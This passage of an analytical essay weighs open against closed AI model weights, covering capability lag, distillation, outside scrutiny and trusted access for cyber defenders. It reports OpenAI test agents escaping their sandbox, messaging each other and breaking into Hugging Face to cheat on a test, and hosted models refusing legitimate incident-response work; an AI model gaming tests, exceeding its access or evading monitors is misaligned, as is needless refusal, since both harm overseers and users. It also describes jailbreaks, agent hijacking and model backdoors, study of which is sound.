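|---|---|---|
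| UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

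Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tasks differ in length. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks open models can look strong but generalise less well, and he suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks. Such a model would do well on short, familiar problems but struggle to carry out a long attack. Anthropic sells closed models, which gives Clark an interest in this view, but UK AISI found the same pattern. It is less sure of the cause, since a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. It also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lag on those networks as weaker evidence.

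General ability, hacking and biology are also different things to measure, and a developer may put more effort into one than another. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's tests put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking. However, UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its own results.

A lag in months can also make the difference in ability look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on its general index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. The lag is the time since a closed model passed the open model's current score, and the gap in points is how far closed models have advanced since then. If a new closed model scores much higher, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag grows only over time.

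### The preparation window after Mythos Preview

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone else has something similar. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders for this reason when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, everyone else would have a similar model between early August and early November.

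UK AISI warned that its figure was not a forecast. The figure measured how quickly open models caught up with closed models released up to February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps UK AISI had ever seen, so open developers might take longer to match them.

In Anthropic's tests, an open model roughly matched Mythos Preview in one important skill, producing complete exploits. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the company's main result, which is that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily account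 for a difference that small. GLM-5.2 had produced none in the joint British and American test, so this was a large step for an open model within about two months.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated the danger, also accepts that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

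Barry's hacking index supports a more cautious conclusion. Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not across the whole range of hacking skills.

Epoch AI also tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn a published security fix into an attack. Software makers often publish the code for a fix some time before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that the model could use this interval to build a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on her computer. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attack worked on all six versions released between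 17 September and 26 October. After Epoch AI reported the flaw, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it in the next version.

The same approach failed on Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on it. Anthropic got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but it supplied the model with two flaws that were already public. The cost of an attack evidently depends heavily on the target and on what the attacker already knows. The Firefox result means that defenders can't make use of the window just by finding and fixing a flaw. The fix also has to reach users' computers before attackers can study it.

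For writing exploits at the level of Mythos Preview, the fourth premise held for about four to five months. After August, keeping that model's weights private no longer kept the skill out of circulation. But closed developers had advanced further by then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a much better protected simulated network, with no attack route deliberately built in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The premise may well still hold for abilities like these.

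The remaining gap looks smaller in a November comparison by the testing company Vals, which ran models on two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which cites Wired, an OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. On the harder network, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21. Easy objectives that both models can achieve narrow the gap in overall scores, so only a hard enough test clearly shows the closed models' lead. The DeepSeek runs cost $2 to $3 each and the OpenAI runs $17 to $46.

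None of these tests measures how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, he could see little public sign of trouble, and he said that predictions of disaster could now be proved wrong. A rush of critical security flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October", then came to light, and reports of break-ins increased. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult adjustment.

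A quiet month or a bad one after an open release is weak evidence of how much risk the release added. Misuse of downloaded models is hard to detect, and criminals need time to turn a new tool into a working business. A rise in reported flaws may also come from defenders using both closed and open models to find more of them.

### Distillation

Open models may catch up quickly partly because developers train them on the outputs of closed models, a technique called distillation. Shevlane's case for structured access relied on the difference between using a tool and possessing the information behind it. Distillation blurs this difference because every answer a closed model gives reveals a little of that information.

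To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The second model never receives the first one's weights, and it learns mainly about the subjects the questions covered. Distillation has ordinary uses, such as making a small, cheap version of a large model, and Google sells a service for it. But Google's terms forbid customers to distil Gemini without permission.

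Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that such attempts had become more common over the previous year. It attributed them to private companies and researchers around the world, and it hadn't seen state-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly. In one campaign, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Reasoning is especially valuable for training because it shows how to reach an answer. Google says its systems detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

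A campaign of this size can't produce a frontier model by itself. At 2,000 tokens each, 100,000 answers would total 200 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion, more than 2,000 times as many, to train their fairly small models. Distillation is more likely to improve a model that has already learned most of what it knows, for instance by teaching it to work through difficult problems.

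The most prominent accusation of 2026 came from Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, who said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reports. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export rules. The article cites no direct evidence for either claim. Fable 5 was suspended in June, so the public had it for less than three weeks before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. That might be long enough to collect answers for a final round of training, but those answers can't explain most of what the model can do.

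The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. If this is right, classifiers that stop individual users also keep dangerous skills out of models trained on the answers.

The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less work into hacking, or if Clark is right that the company tuned the model to popular benchmarks. GLM-5.3 also suggests that blocked answers may not hold open models back for long. It wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview only weeks after Kimi K3 had failed to produce a complete one. Z.AI must have found another way to teach the skill, either through its own training or with answers from a less protected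 model.

Hosts can make distillation harder by looking for accounts that send unusually broad sets of questions, showing only summaries of the model's reasoning, or altering answers to make them less useful for training. Google says it has real-time defences that can make distilled models worse. These measures also make the model less useful to honest customers, since someone who sees only a summary of the reasoning has less to go on when checking an answer.

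## Whether outside scrutiny makes open models safer

A developer that hides its model's reasoning to prevent copying also makes the model harder for outsiders to check. Supporters of open weights see outside checking as one of the main benefits of publication. The fifth premise is that such benefits don't make up for the developer's loss of control. The signatories of Nvidia's open letter base their case for outside checking on the record of open-source software.

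### The argument from open-source software

Open-source projects publish their source code, the text programmers write to create software, and let anyone change it. Publication lets more people examine the code and find flaws that its writers missed. Eric Raymond, an early advocate of open source, summed this up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Once the maintainers correct the flaws, users who install the corrections have a safer program.

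A principle from cryptography supports part of the argument. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short secret that the users can easily change, should need protecting. Designers who follow this principle can publish a cipher and invite experts to attack it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A hosted model can meet that condition. Anthropic, for example, has published how it trains its classifiers while keeping control of the weights and user accounts. An open-weight model has no equivalent of the key, because anyone who downloads it has everything needed to run and alter it. The principle is therefore a better argument for publishing the design of safeguards than for publishing weights. It also reveals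 a weakness in closed models, because a developer can't replace stolen weights the way users of a cipher can replace a stolen key.

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it closely. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The program failed to check a length supplied by the other computer, so an attacker could read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in 2014. Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL, with very little money. Openness helped once the flaw was known. The maintainers published a small correction that anyone could check, and large technology companies began to pay for maintaining such projects.

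A maintainer added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, Jia Tan added code that would have let the backdoor's owner run commands on other people's servers, and disguised much of it as test data, which people rarely inspect. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, and he traced the cause before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux. He was able to trace it partly because the code was public, but nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code.

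These two cases show that scrutiny takes people with the time, skill and motivation to look. They aren't enough to judge whether open software is safer than closed software, because outsiders rarely learn how long a flaw in closed software went unnoticed.

### Why weights are harder to inspect and repair

A programmer can point to the place in OpenSSL where the check was missing, but nobody can locate a flaw in Kimi K3 that way, because its behaviour depends on the combined effect of trillions of numbers. In this respect, weights are more like the disguised test data in XZ Utils than readable code. Outsiders mostly examine a model by running it and studying its answers, and they can do much of that through an interface, without having the weights.

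Developers also usually publish weights without the training code and data, so an outsider who finds strange behaviour may be unable to tell whether the developer intended it or bad data caused it.

Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many people's hands, and that any of these people could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Jia Tan needed years to gain control of an official release, but anyone can alter an open model and upload the result under a new name. A user can check that a copy matches the developer's original, but this doesn't show that the original has no backdoor.

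Models are also harder to repair. The OpenSSL maintainers could add the missing check without changing the rest of the program. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour may change others, so sometimes the safest remedy is to return to an older version. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The evaluators found the problem without the weights, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

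Deciding when to publish a flaw is harder for open models than for conventional software. Software researchers usually give the maker time to prepare a fix before publishing. With an open model, waiting gives hosting companies time to add a classifier, but many private copies will never change. Publication then warns responsible users but also tells attackers about a weakness they can keep using.

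A flaw in an open model may also exist in closed ones. Timm and colleagues broke two companies' closed models with the same collection of mostly public techniques. Someone who finds a weakness in an open model can warn the developers of closed models, who can fix their own services. Tse and colleagues count realistic attack testing among the benefits of openness because testers can use the same public tools as attackers. But attackers can also practise on an open model, without risking an account ban, before trying a hosted one. The benefit of outside testing therefore depends on whether testers find and report weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

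### What researchers can do with weights

The strongest case for access to weights comes from interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. A researcher might record a model's internal numbers while it makes true and false statements, then look for a pattern that appears only with the false ones. She can then test whether the pattern causes the false statements by changing it and seeing whether the answers change. An ordinary interface returns only text, so it allows neither step. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

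A host could run such experiments for a researcher and return only the results, much as Shevlane proposed. But the host would see every experiment in advance and could refuse any of them. With published weights, a doctoral student can try an idea that no company would have approved.

Tampering research also requires more than the ability to query a model. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia, it recovered biology knowledge that a defence had seemed to remove. Someone who could only ask the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Researchers could have discovered the recovery through a fine-tuning service if the host had allowed the experiment. Published weights would not have been enough for the team's main result, which required training models from scratch with and without certain documents.

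By contrast, outsiders can often measure a model's abilities through an interface. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so their overall estimate relied on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than the estimates for other models. With the weights, they could have run the model on their own machines and chosen the tests themselves.

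The two institutes got closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. Testers without that access may learn little about what closed models can do. SaferAI's unfinished hacking test of Claude Opus 4.7 is an example.

Published weights also let outsiders examine a model separately from its developer's service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which filters requests, with the published weights running on another company's computers without that filter. Agarwal didn't need the hardware to run Kimi K3, but the comparison did depend on Moonshot letting other companies host it. But the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference in behaviour could come from the reasoning, the filter or both.

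Testers of open models don't need the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own and the risks they pose, tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. It tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1 with no company involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also occasionally tests closed models this way after release, but then it has only the access that customers get.

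Outside researchers' independence matters most when they check a developer's claims. They can download gpt-oss and try to disprove OpenAI's conclusion that attackers could not raise it to "High" capability, though few have OpenAI's training system or a comparable budget. They would need OpenAI's permission to do the same with o3.

### What closed developers show outsiders

Bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws, give outsiders the least access. Participants in Anthropic's tests saw the model's answers but not its weights or other people's conversations. The company running a bounty sets its rules and can exclude anyone. Even so, this access is enough to find a jailbreak, which is what most attackers want.

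Selected testers get more access than ordinary users. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 so they could study deception, hacking and laboratory planning with their own methods. In June 2026 it gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's full reasoning, which ordinary users don't see. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, so readers can't know what it would have written without those restrictions.

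Government testers work under voluntary agreements, so a company can decline to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and programs on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with an attack on the model, CAISI could, about half the time, take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where she had logged in. Part of the problem was in the software around the model, so someone with only the weights would not have found it.

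Outsiders can also assess a company's reasoning if they see its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had given METR access and METR still published this criticism, so invited reviewers can reach unwelcome conclusions. But the public sees only the reviews that companies permit and has no comparable record of those they refuse.

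### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were nevertheless seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

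Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, gives outsiders more access than any earlier arrangement described here. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators have weaker terms; SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

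Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and its first choice, Faculty, drew criticism. Anthropic will pay for the work itself, and Faculty's owner, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

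ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's work shows that a company can give outside researchers the access they need for interpretability research without publishing its weights.

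The terms give the assessors less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. METR's assessment will also be narrower than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but thinks OpenAI has retreated from its September pledge. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

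Some problems would remain even with unlimited permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, but they had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. In a later project, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a model's weights would not have given outsiders the records needed for the investigation or access to the monitoring system tested in the later project.

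### Which safety questions need weights

The kind of access an outsider needs depends on the question.

| Safety question | Access needed | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people jailbreak the service? | An ordinary account | The host |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | Weights, or an interface with safeguards off | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| How easily can people undo its safeguards by fine-tuning? | Weights, or a fine-tuning service that allows the test | The developer, unless the weights are public |
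| What inside the model causes a behaviour? | Weights, or supervised access to its internal numbers | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| How are customers misusing it? | Usage logs | The host |
| Did training encourage a behaviour? | Training data and records | The developer |
| Does the developer's risk assessment hold up? | Its evidence and internal documents | The developer |

Publishing weights removes the developer's power to refuse in three of these rows. An open-weight developer can still keep its training records and internal documents as private as any closed company does. Publishing weights also makes misuse harder to study, though even the embedded evaluators at Anthropic can't see customer data, so they can't independently check the company's reports about the accounts it bans.

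Open weights are more likely to help outsiders understand models than to make the published model safer. Research findings can improve later models, including closed ones, but existing copies keep their flaws. Much of this research can be done without making the most dangerous models public. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, learned a good deal about tampering from fairly small models. But such findings may not hold for frontier models, and if all frontier models were closed, researchers would need a company's permission to find out.

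## Whether open models help defenders more than attackers

Supporters of open weights, including the signatories of Nvidia's open letter, also claim that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers. They cite a break-in that Hugging Face disclosed eight days before the letter appeared.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that normally screen customers' requests. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks found previously unknown flaws in that service, used them to get online and searched for the answers, which they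 guessed Hugging Face might have.

The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected access keys and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of these failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but an automated attacker can try something else almost at once.

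Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to work out which keys the intruder had taken and which of its actions were decoys. They first gave the attack records to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and that they refused "a large part of that work". The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the keys in it in-house. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

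The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

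They are right that safeguards can lock out defenders when they most need access. The case also shows an advantage of local models that better classifiers wouldn't remove. Attack records often contain working passwords, so a company has good reason not to send the records to anyone else during a break-in.

But GLM-5.2 did less than some headlines implied. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits the Chinese model with reining in the attacker, but Hugging Face says it used the model to reconstruct what the attacker had done. Many companies lack the staff and hardware that let Hugging Face run a large model at short notice. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, yet it drew a narrower conclusion than its supporters, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and test a model they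 can run themselves before they need it.

Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American models that had refused. This overlooks American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, though gpt-oss was almost a year old by then and may not have been good enough.

### What OpenAI's control did not prevent

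The attacking models were closed, and OpenAI was running them on its own computers. OpenAI had every control that the case for controlled access relies on, but hadn't applied the most useful ones to these tests. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the compromised service, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

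OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors. In a separate test, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

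These results count against OpenAI's testing practices more than against controlled access. If an equally capable model had been public, anyone could have run it with the same safeguards missing, and nobody could have withdrawn it afterwards. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had led the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. The case does weaken any claim that a model is safe simply because its developer hasn't released it.

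### Why a request rarely reveals its purpose

A responder at Hugging Face might copy a command from the attack records and ask a model what the command does, what the intruder would have gained from it, and what the intruder would probably try next. An attacker whose command had just failed could ask the same questions about the same command, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot tell the two apart. Defenders also need working attacks, because the surest way to check a repair is to repeat the attack and see whether it fails.

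The man who broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex said that he was doing authorised work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, notes that repeating this claim got him past every objection the models raised, and concludes that nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. A host that believes everyone who claims to be a defender drops its safeguards for attackers too, but if it believes nobody, most of the people it turns away will be honest, because real misuse is rare.

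A host can do better by checking users' identities and permission in advance. CNA reports that Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters after the break-in that developers should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, was more worried about restrictions that limit defenders while attackers can find capable models elsewhere.

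### Trusted access

Anthropic took the most restrictive approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners were to search their own and shared software for flaws before attackers had a similar model.

OpenAI gave access to more people than Anthropic did. In February it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a small number of organisations. A week after Anthropic's announcement, it added higher tiers, the top one including GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic considered its model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI wanted as many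 defenders as possible to have its tools, as long as it could keep attackers out.

By August many security teams were complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's current rules combine them with its newer models.

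| Access | Main uses | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised security models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Writing, reviewing and patching code | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, developing and checking exploits | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

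Hugging Face's analysis of its attack records would fall under Daybreak Blue. But OpenAI gave the company trusted access only after the break-in, so nobody knows whether the approved service would have handled the whole analysis.

Blue adds almost nothing for offensive work. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of advanced requests with its standard safeguards and about 2% through Blue, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%. These requests included ones about bypassing logins or gaining higher privileges on a system. Blue's low rate is consistent with its purpose, but a company that wants to prove that a flaw in its own product is exploitable will probably need Red.

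The strongest models also reach the fewest defenders. OpenAI applies standard safeguards when Blue members use GPT-6.2 Astra, and when they use GPT-6 Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval. This makes sense if more capable models are more dangerous, but defenders also need those models more.

OpenAI requires members of both tiers to prove their identity, accept continuous monitoring and sign binding agreements. It also requires hardware security keys, small devices that users need to log in. The keys are a sensible precaution because criminals already steal ordinary AI accounts, and an account with fewer safeguards would be worth more to them.

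### What the restricted models achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Progress had previously depended on how fast people could find flaws, but Anthropic wrote that it now depended on how fast they could confirm flaws, report them to the software's makers and fix them.

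In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been repaired yet. He also disputed the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details others would need to check.

Anthropic has since kept a public ledger of findings. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined it after five months and found it inconsistent. One list had 70 entries from the standard public catalogue of flaws, while the main ledger had 82. For a similar catalogue run by GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the numbers were 49 and 77. None of these added up to the 421 repairs Anthropic claimed. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the dates in it didn't show when each finding became public. VulnCheck still considers tools like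 Claude very valuable for finding flaws. The repairs may still have happened, but without better records, outsiders can't judge how much protection the restricted release provided.

It's also hard to say how many defenders the restrictions hurt. Only one person needs to find a flaw in a web browser, and once the browser's makers release a fix, it can protect users who have never used the model. A closed developer can therefore help people who don't have access to its model. OpenAI is doing this through Patch the Planet, a project Uren mentions, in which it works with the security company Trail of Bits to improve open-source software.

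By contrast, someone inside a company has to defend its own network, because nobody else has its settings, private programs or records of a break-in. This is where defenders left out of trusted access lose the most. They include small firms that never applied, researchers without an employer to vouch for them, and hospitals that are not allowed to send records to an outside host. All of them can use an open model if they can find the hardware and someone who knows how to use the model.

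### What defenders have done with open models

Besides the Hugging Face case, there is growing evidence that open models can find flaws. Uren writes that researchers are getting better at finding flaws with open models, even ones weaker than the best closed models, and cites work by the security researchers Niels Provos and Karsten Nohl. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 also helped defenders, because it led to a fix.

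A developer said that Kimi K3 had repaired 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, for a total of $250. SiliconANGLE (2026) cautions that this is one user's account and that nobody can compare costs without knowing what the work involved. The refusals are plausible given what happened to Hugging Face, but the number of bugs repaired is little evidence of how Kimi K3 compares with a closed model that is allowed to do the same work.

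Tests that directly compare open and closed models mostly measure attack skills. In one independent evaluation that Uren describes, Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi K3 later trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, but that test requires a working attack, which defenders often don't need. A defender reviewing her own code has to find the flaw and write a safe repair. If open models lag less on those tasks than on writing exploits, their attack scores understate their usefulness for defence, but none of these tests measured repairs.

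A weaker model that answers can be more useful to a defender than a stronger one that refuses. This applies less to defenders with Daybreak Red access, who can use the stronger model with few refusals. Open models therefore have the greatest advantage for work that must stay private and for defenders who aren't in the access programmes.

### Who finds the flaw and how fast the repair arrives

Attackers can download any open model that defenders can. This equal access favours defenders if they can find flaws and install repairs before attackers find the same flaws.

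Suppose a program contains one serious flaw. Its makers would take ten days on average to find it, and attackers, who put in less effort, would take 40. If each side's daily chance of success stays constant, the makers find it first 80% of the time. But users are safe only after they install the repair, and attackers keep searching until then. If users install it 30 days after the makers find the flaw, the chance that they are protected before attackers find it is only 38%.

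Now suppose a new model makes anyone who has it four times as fast at searching.

| Who has the new model | Makers find the flaw first | Users protected in time, repair takes 30 days | Users protected in time, repair takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 38% | 71% |
| Both sides | 80% | 4% | 49% |
| Makers only | 94% | 44% | 83% |
| Attackers only | 50% | 2% | 30% |

When both sides get the model, they speed up equally, so the first race doesn't change. The second race gets much worse for the makers. Attackers now need ten days on average, so a repair that takes 30 days usually arrives too late. To be as safe as before, users would have to install it within seven and a half days. Equal access to a faster tool therefore favours attackers unless repairs speed up about as much as searches do.

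The last two rows explain much of the disagreement between the camps. If attackers will get the model anyway, defenders are better off having it too, as the letter's signatories say. Defenders are better off still if a developer can keep the model from attackers while the makers use it. The choice depends on how well the developer's controls work and whether an equally good model is already free to download, which are the third and fourth premises.

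Real software makers have advantages that the example leaves out. They can search a program for flaws before they release it, when attackers have no copy, and they can usually read all of its source code. Each repair also removes a flaw permanently, so a thoroughly searched program should contain fewer flaws over time, unless new code adds them as quickly as they are fixed. If most software went through this process, equal access might eventually favour defence, after first causing a dangerous period.

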